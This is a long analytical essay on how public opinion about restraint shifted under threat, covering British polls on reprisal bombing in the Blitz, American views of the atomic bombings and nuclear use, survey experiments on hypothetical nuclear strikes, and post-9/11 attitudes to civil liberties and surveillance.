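In October 1940 the British Institute of Public Opinion, the country's first polling organisation, founded three years earlier, asked about 2,100 people whether, "in view of the indiscriminate German bombing of this country", they would approve if the Royal Air Force did the same to German civilians. 46% approved and 46% disapproved, according to Airminded's *Vox pops — I*, a post on a historian's air power blog. In April 1941 the institute asked about 2,200 people again, this time without mentioning German bombing, and 54% approved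 while 37% disapproved. The Te Awamutu Courier's *Reprisals* (1941), a New Zealand newspaper's printing of a broadcast talk by News Chronicle editor Gerald Barry, gives the April result as 53% to 38%.

The rise of seven or eight points is real, since chance could account for only about three points between samples of this size. The April sample contained more women, 55% against 46%, but even a 20-point gap between the sexes would have moved the total by less than two points. The October question reminded people of what Germany was doing, which probably raised approval, so the true shift may have been larger than the polls show. Barry still thought the shift was smaller than the newspaper clamour had led people to expect. After seven months of raids, well over a third of the public opposed doing the same to Germany.

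In April the institute also recorded people's reasons. The largest group, 37% of those asked, wanted to give the Germans a taste of it or cited an eye for an eye. Only 10% thought that bombing civilians would end the war sooner, break German morale or stop the raids on Britain. About 15% opposed it because it would make Britain as bad as Hitler or because the country should keep its hands clean. Another 8% called it futile or feared that it would rebound on Britain, and 10% called it unwise and a waste of bombs that should fall on military targets. So roughly one Briton in seven gave the moral reason behind the prewar condemnations, although some of those who wanted to keep to military targets may have had moral reasons too.

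When the News Chronicle published the result by district, it concluded that people wanted reprisals less the more bombing they had experienced.

| District | Approved | Disapproved | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner London | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| Midlands | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Outer London and the south-east | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Glasgow and Clydeside | 54% | 43% | 4% |
| West Riding of Yorkshire | 65% | 28% | 7% |
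| North Riding, Cumberland and Westmorland | 76% | 15% | 9% |

Airminded's *The other vector* traces how this conclusion soon became the firmer claim that people in bombed cities opposed reprisals. The psychologist P. E. Vernon wrote in October 1941 that heavily bombed people did not generally favour reprisals, citing what was probably this Gallup poll. Political scientists later relied on his article. Tom Harrisson, who had run Mass-Observation, a project that collected reports on everyday life in Britain, reached a similar view after the war.

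The table supports a weaker claim. Inner Londoners, who had been through the worst of the Blitz, split almost evenly, and the two-point gap between them is too small to be meaningful in a local sample. In every other district, including the badly bombed Midlands and Clydeside, more people approved than disapproved. The gap between 45% in inner London and 76% in the rural north is too large to be chance, but these places differed in many ways besides bombing, and nobody had polled them on the question before the raids. Bombing may have weakened the wish for revenge, or Londoners may have been less vengeful to begin with.

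Other sources contradict the pattern. Airminded's *Vox pops — II* collects the Daily Mail's reports on the letters it received about reprisals. On 25 September 1940 three quarters of all letters demanded ruthless reprisals, and about one in 80 took the opposite view. By 2 October a third of those who wrote about reprisals opposed them. The Mail noted at the end of September that none of the opposing letters had come from the London district. Letters are weak evidence because only people with strong feelings write them and editors choose what to print. The Times, which tried to reflect the balance of its postbag, published 28 letters on each side. Still, demands for reprisals in the Mail's letters fell once newspapers reported British raids on Berlin, so some of the writers may mainly have wanted to see Britain hit back.

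A better test of the public's attitude came in the spring of 1942, when German radio proposed that both sides stop bombing each other's cities. In February the Air Ministry had told Bomber Command to aim at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, and raids had since wrecked the centres of Lübeck and Rostock. Germany had answered with raids on historic English towns such as Exeter, Bath and York. The Ministry of Information's *Public Reaction to German Proposals for a Bombing Truce* (1942) summarises regional officials' reports on how people took the offer. Most people had not heard of it, but those who had were strongly against it, in raided and unraided areas alike. In Portsmouth and Southampton, which had suffered badly, the demand for heavier bombing of Germany was even stronger than in towns that had escaped. The official in the south-west summed up the majority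 view as "Give them more and see who can stick it out the longest". In the north-west, the few supporters of a truce were mostly women in places that bombers had not hit.

These were officials' impressions rather than samples of public opinion, but they suggest that public support for restraint did not depend only on whether the enemy showed it too. If it had, people should have welcomed the offer, which would have restored the bargain Roosevelt proposed in 1939. Some people refused because they distrusted Hitler, which is consistent with conditional support. But while German raids had given people a reason to abandon restraint in 1940, the most common reason for not returning to it in 1942 was that Britain would give up its advantage in the air.

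### From Hiroshima to Korea

By August 1945 American bombers had burned much of Tokyo and many other Japanese cities, so killing civilians from the air was not new. According to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*, the bomb that fell on Hiroshima on 6 August killed about 80,000 people at once and about 60,000 more within the year. A second bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. In a Gallup poll taken between 10 and 15 August, as Japan surrendered, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. Later that month, 69% told Gallup that developing the bomb was a good thing.

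In October, nearly 70% of Americans told pollsters that nobody should ever use atomic weapons again, the museum reports. Since 85% had approved of bombing Hiroshima, more than half of the country must have held both views, unless many people had already changed their minds about the bombing. A person could be grateful that the bomb had ended one war and dread its use in the next, when other countries would have it. But people gave up nothing by opposing its use in October, because the country was at peace and no enemy had a bomb.

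In August 1950, five years after Hiroshima, North Korean forces were driving back American-led troops and threatening to defeat them. Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should use the atom bomb, and 28% said it should, 60% said it should not, and 12% were undecided. This was the first time Americans had answered such a question while their own soldiers were losing a war, and most still opposed using the bomb. Some of them may have feared retaliation, since the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb a year earlier.

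China then entered the war and the fighting settled into a stalemate. In November 1951 Gallup asked about using the bomb "on enemy military targets in Korea", and 40% were in favour, with another 10% in favour under some conditions. Support was much higher than in the earlier poll, but the new question specified military targets and had the United Nations, rather than the United States, dropping the bomb. Gallup does not know whether support had really grown. Few people suggested the bomb without being prompted. When the same poll asked people to say in their own words what the country should do next in Korea, only 9% mentioned the atom bomb, while 27% wanted to fight harder in general and 30% wanted to end the war or make peace.

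*Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) notes that Dwight Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. The fighting stopped in July 1953 without them. This restraint lasted through a long and unpopular war, although no treaty required it and by 1951 public opinion would have been only a modest obstacle to breaking it.

### How Americans came to see Hiroshima

Pollsters have asked about the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1945, with Gallup (2005) asking most consistently. The recent surveys come from Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) and YouGov's *World Wars* (2025). Some surveys let people say they weren't sure, so the last column below counts only those who gave a view.

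| Poll | Approved, or called the bombings justified | Disapproved, or called them unjustified | Approval among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 1945 | 85% | 10% | 89% |
| Gallup, July 1990 | 53% | 41% | 56% |
| Gallup, July 1995 | 59% | 35% | 63% |
| Gallup, July 2005 | 57% | 38% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, 2015 | 56% | 34% | 62% |
| YouGov, April 2025 | 38% | 35% | 52% |
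| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 35% | 31% | 53% |

Approval of the atomic bombings fell by about a third between 1945 and 1990 and then hardly moved for 25 years. It may have fallen again since 2015, but by much less than the drop from 56% to 35% in Pew's polls. Pew interviewed people by telephone in 2015 and didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, which a third of respondents chose in 2025. Question wording also affects the results, as another survey in 2015 found that only 46% called the bombings the right thing to do.

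People turned against the bombings even though most still believed that the bombs had worked. In 2005, 80% of Americans thought the bombings had saved American lives by shortening the war, but only 57% approved of them, so at least 23% accepted the main argument for the bombings without approving of them. Americans were more divided on the effect on Japanese lives, with 47% thinking the bombs had cost more Japanese lives than a longer war would have and 41% thinking they had saved Japanese lives overall.

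Americans have turned against conventional city bombing less than against the atomic bombings. In YouGov's survey, 56% said that the British and American campaigns against German cities were morally justified and 15% said they were not. For the atomic bombings, the figures were 38% and 35%. The enemy differed as well as the weapon, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Americans came to regret the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 more than the killing of civilians. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions eventually put the prewar condemnations into law by forbidding attacks on civilians, including reprisals, although the United States has not ratified it.

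### Imagined wars

In polls about Hiroshima, people judge an event whose outcome they know, so researchers have to use hypothetical scenarios to find out what people would accept in a new war. In a 2013 experiment by Press and colleagues, Americans read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the United States could destroy the laboratory with either conventional or nuclear missiles. The researchers varied the chance that the conventional strike would succeed and kept civilian deaths equal. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both kinds of missile were equally likely to work, and about half preferred it when the conventional strike was half as likely to work as the nuclear one.

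Sagan and Valentino then tested a scenario with no terrorists and more civilian deaths. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* re-creates the choice that Truman is supposed to have faced in 1945. According to Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, the Iranian attack in the scenario kills 2,403 sailors, the number of Americans who died at Pearl Harbor. In 2015, a representative sample chose between an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 56% preferred the strike.

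Another group read that conventional bombs would kill the same 100,000 civilians, and 67% of them preferred the bombing to the invasion, 11 points more than in the group that read about a nuclear strike. Sagan and Valentino report both results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*. Since everything else was the same, the gap measures how much people minded the nuclear weapon itself. The 67% shows how little the principle that armies should not target civilians reduced support for the bombing. Sagan called public support for that principle "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war", as Stanford News reported.

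In another version of the story, almost half preferred the nuclear strike even though it would kill 2 million civilians, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. A further version added a negotiated peace that would leave Ayatollah Khamenei in place as Iran's spiritual leader. More than 40% still chose to kill 100,000 Iranians, and only slightly more took the deal. A commentator at War on the Rocks attributed that result to a hunger for vengeance, because the bomb was no longer necessary to end the war. The British poll of April 1941 gives some support to this reading, since supporters of reprisals cited revenge nearly four times as often as any military benefit.

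The Iran story fixes the number of soldiers at risk, so it cannot show how support changes as a war gets worse. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports an experiment that varied that number. In autumn 2024, nearly 3,000 Americans read versions of the story in which continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 Americans, or which mentioned only political tension at home. Half of each group considered a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and the other half considered one that would kill 2 million.

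When the story mentioned no American deaths, 14% preferred the smaller strike and 15% the larger. At 100 American deaths, more than 20% wanted to use the bomb. Support for the smaller strike rose to 50% at 40,000 deaths, while support for the larger one levelled off, reaching 36%. Across all the versions, 32% supported the smaller strike and 28% the larger, a difference of only four points even though the larger strike would kill twenty times as many civilians.

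The same study found that differences between respondents mattered about as much as the war. It scored respondents on eight attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a nuclear strike. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose one, but highly punitive members of both parties gave nearly identical answers, with 47% of each group choosing the smaller strike. The study concludes that punitiveness explains most of the gap between the parties. That goes a little far, because the eight attitudes also include support for gun rights, Confederate monuments and closing the southern border. A score based partly on Republican positions will account for much of the difference between the parties.

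In a 2025 Pew poll, 51% of men and 20% of women said the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were justified. In the imagined war, however, women were more willing than men to use the bomb in every version that gave a number of American deaths, and less willing only when the story gave no number. Women seem to have cared more than men about protecting soldiers, which polls about the past alone would not have shown.

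These attitudes are not uniquely American. In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran a similar experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most hawkish and the British the least, with French and American respondents about equal. In general, people were more willing to use nuclear weapons when they would work better than conventional ones, and less willing as civilian deaths rose. Those who valued compatriots' lives far above foreigners', and those who believed in retribution, were the most willing to accept a strike. Researchers have also found attitudes to weapons resembling American ones in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

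### Comparing weapons directly

All of these experiments compare a nuclear strike with one or two alternatives. Allison and colleagues instead ran a *conjoint experiment*, which describes each option by several features and sets every feature at random. Averaging over many comparisons shows how much each feature matters when the others are equal. In their January 2023 survey, the munitions factory supplied Chinese or Russian warships in a conflict with Japan. Each strike had one of six weapon types, a 65% or 95% chance of success, and a death toll of "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. Every respondent judged twenty strikes in ten pairs, for a total of nearly 21,000 judgments.

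Switching from conventional to nuclear weapons lowered average approval by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. Chemical and biological weapons lowered it by about 0.75, and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, by 0.24. Approval of cyberattacks was about the same as for conventional strikes. Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased approval by only 0.18. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike.

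Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence on people's choices, and 71% of respondents rated casualties very important, compared with 58% for the type of weapon. But in the study's estimates, raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 points, less than switching from conventional to nuclear weapons did. People may not know how much the word "nuclear" sways them.

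The word may also have made respondents imagine extra deaths. A massive death toll cut approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but approval of a nuclear strike by only 0.30, perhaps because respondents already assumed that a nuclear strike would be a massacre. If so, part of their apparent aversion to the weapon is aversion to the deaths they expected. The researchers could have checked this by giving exact death tolls, but they avoided them because precise numbers can numb people.

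The perceived likelihood of a counterattack does not explain the ranking. About 87% of respondents expected China to hit back hard after a conventional strike and about 88% after a chemical one, and they thought retaliation more likely after a biological strike than after a nuclear one. But they did not say how bad they thought the retaliation would be. Nuclear retaliation would be much worse than conventional retaliation, so people who fear it have a practical reason to rank nuclear strikes last.

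In the 2026 study, 76% of respondents turned down the more reliable nuclear strike, whereas half of the 2013 respondents wanted the nuclear option when it was twice as likely to work. Allison and colleagues point out that their respondents had several weapons to choose from and faced nuclear-armed enemies. The stakes also differed. Al-Qaeda with a nuclear weapon threatens American cities, and in the Iran story the bomb saves 20,000 soldiers, but a munitions factory in a war over East China Sea resources threatens few Americans directly. The 2026 study shows that an aversion to nuclear use exists when there is little to gain from overcoming it, but not how well that aversion would hold in a desperate war.

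### Taboo or calculation

In the 2024 experiment, the share of respondents who refused to use the smaller bomb shrank steadily as the number of American soldiers at risk grew. If the aversion to nuclear weapons were a taboo, that share would have stayed the same. Roughly one in seven would use the bomb without hearing of any American deaths, another 36% would use it by the time 40,000 soldiers were at risk, and the remaining half would still refuse. For more than a third of the public, then, the objection depends on how many American lives are at risk.

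The half who refused at 40,000 deaths did not all hold a nuclear taboo either. Continuing the ground war would kill 40,000 people and the strike would kill 100,000, so someone who only counted lives would also have refused, even with no particular objection to nuclear weapons. Some respondents explained their choice that way. Others wrote that nuclear use would turn the world against the United States or encourage other countries to follow, which is also a judgement about consequences. Others said that killing civilians was wrong even if it would save American soldiers' lives. The results group all these respondents together. Comparisons with equal death tolls give better evidence that people object to the weapon itself, and both the 11-point gap in the Iran study and the ranking of weapons in the 2026 study point to a real but limited aversion.

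If people weigh the lives a bomb would save, they do so inconsistently. In the 2024 experiment, support was lower when the bomb would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would cut them from 8,000 to none, although both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers. Support also depended on the options offered. Among respondents who had first considered only a strike that would kill 2 million people, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 28% to 40% when they were also shown one that would kill 100,000. The increase came from 169 people who had preferred the ground war and switched to the smaller bomb. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". A government could similarly win over part of the public by presenting a limited strike as the moderate choice.

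Information can also reduce support for nuclear attacks. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, an antiwar group's summary of an experiment, reports that vivid details of a nuclear attack's effects made Americans less willing to support one, for both moral and self-interested reasons. The researchers concluded that the nuclear taboo, if it exists, is fragile. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino's later work likewise found that attitudes shift with the arguments people encounter in press reports. Wartime attitudes therefore depend partly on whether people see pictures of the victims, which reached the public only slowly after Hiroshima.

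The Korean War provides a real-world check on the experiments. In August 1950, with defeat in sight, 28% of Americans favoured using the atom bomb, half the share who preferred a nuclear strike in the hypothetical Iran war. Unlike participants in the experiments, respondents in 1950 could say that they had no opinion, did not have to choose between the bomb and a stated number of dead soldiers, and had no guarantee that the bomb would end the war. A public at war gets no such guarantee, so the experiments probably overstate how many people would demand a nuclear strike. They may be a better guide to how many would accept one if a president promised that it would bring the soldiers home.

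## Surveillance and civil liberties after 9/11

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. In the months that followed, Americans had to decide how far to let their government watch, search and detain people to prevent another attack. Civil liberties, the rights that protect individuals from the state, limited these powers. For example, police normally need a warrant to search a home. Unlike the bans on gas and city bombing, which mostly protected foreigners, these limits protected the people answering the polls.

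American governments had set aside civil liberties before 9/11. *A Climate of Threat and Vulnerability* (Davis 2007) lists Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, and the internment of more than 120,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. After 9/11, however, pollsters repeated several of the same questions for ten to twenty years, which makes it the best-recorded case of how a shock to public opinion fades.

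### What people would give up in late 2001

Political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver ran a national survey between 15 November 2001 and 14 January 2002. They interviewed 1,450 people, including extra black and Latino respondents. Each question paired a statement favouring security with one favouring civil liberties, and respondents chose the one they agreed with more. One pair was general. Respondents could agree that Americans would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, or that they should preserve their freedoms above all, even if some risk remained. The other eight pairs covered specific measures.

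Davis repeated the survey in early 2003 and in the second half of 2004, each time reinterviewing some of the original respondents and adding a new sample. The table shows the share who chose the civil liberties side.

| Issue | Late 2001 | Early 2003, fresh sample | Late 2004, fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up some liberties, in the abstract | 55% | 50% | 42% |
| Nonviolent protest | 90% | 88% | 93% |
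| Racial profiling by police | 82% | 81% | 85% |
| Searches without a warrant | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Wiretapping | 65% | 60% | 61% |
| Detaining noncitizens indefinitely | 51% | 57% | 62% |
| A national identity card | 46% | 46% | 41% |
| Teachers criticising anti-terrorism policy | 38% | 47% | 48% |
| Guilt by association with terrorist groups | 28% | 24% | 27% |

In the first survey, 45% were ready to give up some liberties in the abstract, but only 35% accepted wiretapping and 25% accepted searches without a warrant. Yet 72% would have made it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation, whatever the member had done. Fewer than 1% chose security on every question, and 8% chose liberty on every question. A single number for "willingness to trade liberty for security" therefore leaves out most of what people thought. They were most protective of rights they might need themselves, and least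 protective when a measure targeted people they linked with the enemy.

Many of these opinions were also loosely held. Davis and Silver challenged people after they had answered. When asked to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, 42% of those who had accepted indefinite detention moved towards civil liberties. When asked to suppose that detention would prevent crimes, 43% of those who had opposed it moved towards security. Opposition to racial profiling was firmer, and 70% of its opponents did not change their answer when the interviewer suggested that some groups were more likely to commit crimes.

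### Threat and trust

Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, linked these answers to how threatened people felt. Respondents who were very concerned about another attack on the country chose the civil liberties side 53% of the time, compared with 61% of those who were somewhat concerned and about 69% of those who were not very concerned. Worry about the country mattered more than worry about personal safety, such as when flying or opening mail.

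A greater sense of threat narrowed political differences but did not remove them. By the survey's estimates, an extreme liberal who was very worried about another attack would take the civil liberties side on 64% of the questions, compared with 66% for an extreme conservative who was not worried at all. Black Americans were more protective of civil liberties than white Americans, at 67% against 58%, and remained so at every level of concern. Davis suggests that black respondents may have felt threatened by both terrorists and the government.

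The effect of threat was clear but not large. The correlation between concern about another attack and support for civil liberties was −0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Differences in concern therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's answers. A later meta-analysis by the political scientist Amélie Godefroidt, which pooled the results of hundreds of studies, found that terrorism tended to make people more hostile to outsiders, more conservative and more supportive of their leaders, but the average effects were modest and depended on the kind of attack and the country. Both the 9/11 attacks and the shift in opinion that followed were large by comparison.

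Trust in government mattered about as much as threat. By the survey's estimates, a person who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government would take the civil liberties side 67% to 72% of the time, while a person who felt threatened and always trusted it would do so 46% to 50% of the time. Davis and Silver argued that fear led people to give up liberties only if they trusted the government. The evidence that threat and trust each have an effect is solid, but the evidence that one strengthens the other is weaker. When Davis added a term for this to his statistical model, the estimate was smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

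Trust in government was unusually high when the first survey began. In March 2001, 30% of Americans trusted the government to do what is right just about always or most of the time. Soon after the attacks the figure was 65%, and by December it had dropped to 49%. This rally effect meant that the government asked for new powers when people were most willing to grant them.

Some people may also have hidden their doubts. Davis draws on the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who sense the public mood is against them stay quiet, which makes the mood look more one-sided than it is. In late 2001, objecting to new police powers risked sounding unpatriotic. If objectors gave interviewers the safe answer, the polls overstated how far opinion had moved, and part of the later recovery came from people again saying what they had thought all along. Nobody ran the list experiments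 that could have tested this.

### How long half the rise took to fade

Gallup asked whether the government should take all steps necessary to prevent terrorism, even if it violated people's basic civil liberties, or stop short of violating them. In January 2002, four months after the attacks, the public was about evenly split, with 47% willing to accept violations and 49% unwilling. The share willing fell to 40% in June 2002, 33% in September 2002, 31% in December 2005 and 25% in August 2011. If support fell steadily between the June and September 2002 polls, half of the total 22-point decline had happened by early August 2002, about 11 months after the attacks.

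Gallup has no reading from before 9/11, so this calculation measures only the fall in willingness. Willingness was probably higher than 47% in the first weeks, in which case it passed the halfway point even sooner. Carlson (2002), in *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising*, described the change as priorities returning to normal as the shock subsided. Older people were slowest to change, with 49% of those aged 65 and over still willing to accept violations in September 2002.

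Pew Research Center asked whether the average person would need to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. This question is better for measuring the rise because pollsters had already asked it three times in the 1990s. Most of the later figures come from Pew Research Center's *Ten Years after 9/11* (2011), and one comes from Pew Research Center (2009). The published figures from the 1990s leave out people with no opinion, so the last column leaves them out for every year. The table starts in 1996 because the first poll, in April 1995, came just after another attack.

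| Poll | Necessary | Not necessary | Necessary, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 and April 1997 | | | 32% |
| Weeks after 9/11 | 55% | 35% | 61% |
| August 2002 | 49% | 45% | 52% |
| August 2006 | 43% | 50% | 46% |
| 2009 | 27% | 65% | 29% |
| August 2011 | 40% | 54% | 43% |

The attacks raised the figure from 32% to 61%, so half of the rise had faded when it fell to 46.5%. It was 52% in August 2002, 11 months after the attacks, and 46% in August 2006. If it fell steadily between those dates, it reached 46.5% about 55 months after the attacks, or a little over four and a half years.

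This estimate is rough. It would be about three and a quarter years if the 2002 and 2006 polls had both come out two points lower, which is within sampling error. The decline was also uneven. Nearly a third of the rise disappeared in the first 11 months, and the rest went slowly. By 2009 the figure was slightly below its 1990s level, but two years later it was back at 43%.

The two questions probably give such different answers because a person can expect that some sacrifice will be necessary, and so answer yes to Pew, without wanting the government to violate basic rights. Acceptance of violations had half faded within a year, while the belief that people would have to give up some freedom because of terrorism lasted much longer. The gap remained in 2011, when Gallup found 25% willing to see liberties violated and Pew found 40% who thought that giving some up was necessary. In the same year,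 nearly two thirds told AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre, that it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights and freedoms.

Support for giving up liberties fell faster after an earlier attack. In April 1995, after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, 53% of those with an opinion told the Los Angeles Times that giving up some liberties would be necessary. Eleven months later, 32% said so when another pollster asked the same question. Police quickly caught the Oklahoma City bombers, who were Americans, while 9/11 led to two long wars and years of warnings that kept the threat in the news.

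Davis's surveys show much less recovery than Gallup's or Pew's. In his fresh samples, an average of 59% of people chose civil liberties across the nine questions in late 2001, 58% in early 2003 and 59% in late 2004. People became more willing to let teachers criticise policy and less willing to detain noncitizens, but they moved 13 points towards security on the abstract question. Among the 349 original respondents who stayed for all three surveys, 54% still chose liberty on that question, so the fall may partly reflect who agreed to take part. Davis concluded that Americans became more protective of their liberties over time, but the repeated interviews support this only modestly, with the share of people who chose liberty on most questions rising from 61% to 65%.

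Support for specific measures changed little in other polls. Pew found that support for a national identity card fell from 70% just after the attacks to 59% a year later, and was 57% in both 2006 and 2011. Support for government monitoring of credit card purchases was 43% in 2002 and 42% in 2011. The more intrusive measures were unpopular from the start. Three days after the attacks, Gallup found that 65% opposed making it easier for the authorities to read mail and email or tap phones in secret, and opposition had grown to 73% by July 2005. Support for random street searches stayed at 29% over the same period.

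Views on torture did not follow the pattern of recovery. In October 2001, Gallup found that 45% of Americans were willing to have the government torture known terrorists who had information about future attacks, and in January 2005 it found 39%. Pew asked a different question, whether torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information could be justified, and the share answering "often" or "sometimes" rose from 43% in July 2004 to 53% in August 2011. By then the parties were divided, with 71% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats giving those answers. Apparently, a norm weakened by a shock can keep weakening after the shock fades if a party's leaders defend the practice.

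### Fear stayed while trust fell

Most of the evidence is against the idea that support for civil liberties recovered because people felt less threatened. *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart 2018) collects long series of polls about terrorism. The share of Americans who worried that they or a family member might become a victim jumped to 58% after 9/11, fell to around 40% by the end of 2001 and stayed there. In late 2013, more than 70% still thought an attack that killed large numbers of Americans was likely in the near future. By then the government had spent more than a trillion dollars on domestic security without making people feel safer.

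Fear of terrorism fell on some measures, but not at the right time to explain the recovery in support for civil liberties. In Gallup polls, the share of respondents who thought further terrorism was very or somewhat likely in the next several weeks fell from 85% in October 2001 to 38% in August 2011. It barely changed between December 2001 (62%) and September 2002 (60%), while the share willing to see liberties violated fell by 14 points.

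Confidence in the government fits the timing better. In Washington Post–ABC News polls, the share with a great deal or a good deal of confidence in the government's ability to prevent attacks dropped by more than 20 points after January 2002 and never recovered. When Davis followed individuals over time, he found that changes in how threatened they felt did not predict changes in their views on liberty between one survey and the next, but their trust in the government did. People who trusted the government more at the first survey were more willing to trade liberty for security at the second, and people whose trust later rose also became more willing to do so. The correlation between concern about another attack and support for civil liberties also weakened, from −0.24 to −0.13.

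Another reason fear alone does not produce support for surveillance is that most people may not see security and liberty as opposed. Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020) made this point in *Assessing Dimensions of the Security-Liberty Trade-off in the United States*, objecting that Davis and Silver's paired statements forced people to choose between the two. They used a 2007 survey of 1,036 people that asked about five measures, including wiretaps, the collection of phone records and airport X-rays. For each measure, the survey asked separately whether it would help to reduce terrorism and whether it violated the privacy of people like the respondent.

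Depending on the measure, only 6% to 26% of respondents thought it both worked and violated their privacy. These were the only people who faced a real trade-off between privacy and security. On average, more than a third thought a measure violated their privacy and did not work, and about as many thought it worked without violating their privacy. People who felt more threatened by terrorism were more supportive of a measure only if they believed it worked.

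This weakens the idea that frightened people knowingly give up freedom for safety. Most supporters of surveillance did not think they were giving anything up, and most opponents did not expect any benefit from it. Support could also have faded without any change in fear, because people who lose confidence in the government may stop believing that its measures work. But the 2007 survey came six years after the attacks, by which time the parties had taken opposite sides on surveillance. Krueger and colleagues found that people's views followed their political values and the messages of party leaders. In October 2001, when few prominent Democrats criticised the president, more people may have seen the new powers as a sacrifice worth making.

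### The Patriot Act and the ratchet

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. It made it easier for the authorities to obtain phone, email and financial records and allowed them to search a property and tell its owner later. Public opinion was then at its most permissive, but on Gallup's measure most of that shift had reversed by the law's first anniversary. The law lasted much longer, as Vice President Dick Cheney had expected in October 2001, when he said that the new security measures would become "permanent features in our kind of way of life".

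*Whose Rights?* (Brooks and Manza, 2013) describes how other measures became permanent after people challenged them. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect Americans' messages without the court approval that a 1978 law required. In 2008, after journalists exposed the programme, Congress passed a law that authorised such surveillance retroactively. In 2006 the Supreme Court struck down Bush's military courts for terrorism suspects because Congress had not approved them, and Congress then did so. That year it also made most of the Patriot Act's temporary sections permanent. The policies largely survived when Democrats took over Congress and Barack Obama succeeded Bush.

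Scholars disagree about the public's part in this ratchet. Mueller and Stewart think public fear drove the security effort and politicians mostly followed. Brooks and Manza also give public opinion an important role, but through path dependence, in which a policy creates its own support. Agencies and companies come to depend on it, politicians fear the blame for removing it, and citizens get used to it. In their surveys of 2007, 2009 and 2010, attitudes to counterterrorism policies barely changed, even though the presidency changed hands. Their experiments suggested that policy changes tended to increase support for such practices or leave it unchanged, rather than reduce it.

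People could endorse liberty in principle and still accept laws that limited it, so politicians had little reason to repeal those laws. In September 2002, 62% told Gallup that the government should not violate basic liberties to fight terrorism, but only 15% thought the Bush administration had gone too far, while 55% said it had been about right and 26% said it had not gone far enough. In Davis's surveys, the share who thought the Patriot Act would make them more secure fell only from 62% in 2003 to 58% in 2004, although the share who thought it would reduce their civil liberties rose from 40% to 46%. As late as 2015, 55% said the government's anti-terrorism programmes did not violate their own liberties.

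Public opinion cannot explain the secret expansion of surveillance, however. Most Americans opposed easier wiretapping even in the week of the attacks, and by 2002 only 33% told Pew that the government should monitor personal phone calls and emails. The NSA's programme went further than most people would have approved, and they could not object because they did not know about it. After its exposure, opinion was more divided. In January 2006, 51% found it acceptable for the NSA to listen in on "people suspected of involvement with terrorism" without court approval (Pew Research Center, 2013), but the question did not mention the ordinary Americans whose messages the agency also collected.

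### Snowden's disclosures and the reform of 2015

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists classified documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. In the first days, 56% of the public called the tracking of phone records through secret court orders acceptable and 41% did not. Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018) shows that opinion shifted slowly on a broader question, with disapproval of the collection of phone and internet data rising from 47% in June to 53% the following January.

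Views of anti-terrorism policy in general moved much more. Since 2004 Pew had asked whether people worried more that the policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough to protect the country. In October 2010, 32% said too far and 47% not far enough. Pew Research Center's *July 2013 Political Survey* (2013) found 47% saying too far and 35% not far enough, the first time that "too far" had led. The data collection had the support of 57% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans, the opposite of what their views on civil liberties under Bush would suggest. Both parties were split, as was the House of Representatives, which narrowly defeated an amendment to scale back the phone programme on 24 July, according to Pew Research Center.

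The change in opinion was brief. By 2014, after the Islamic State group had seized territory in Iraq and Syria, 50% of Americans told Pew that the policies had not gone far enough and 35% that they had gone too far. The "too far" share had risen 15 points since 2010, but it lost 12 of them in little more than a year. The blog emptywheel quoted the 2014 figures but criticised the question for posing the issue as a balance.

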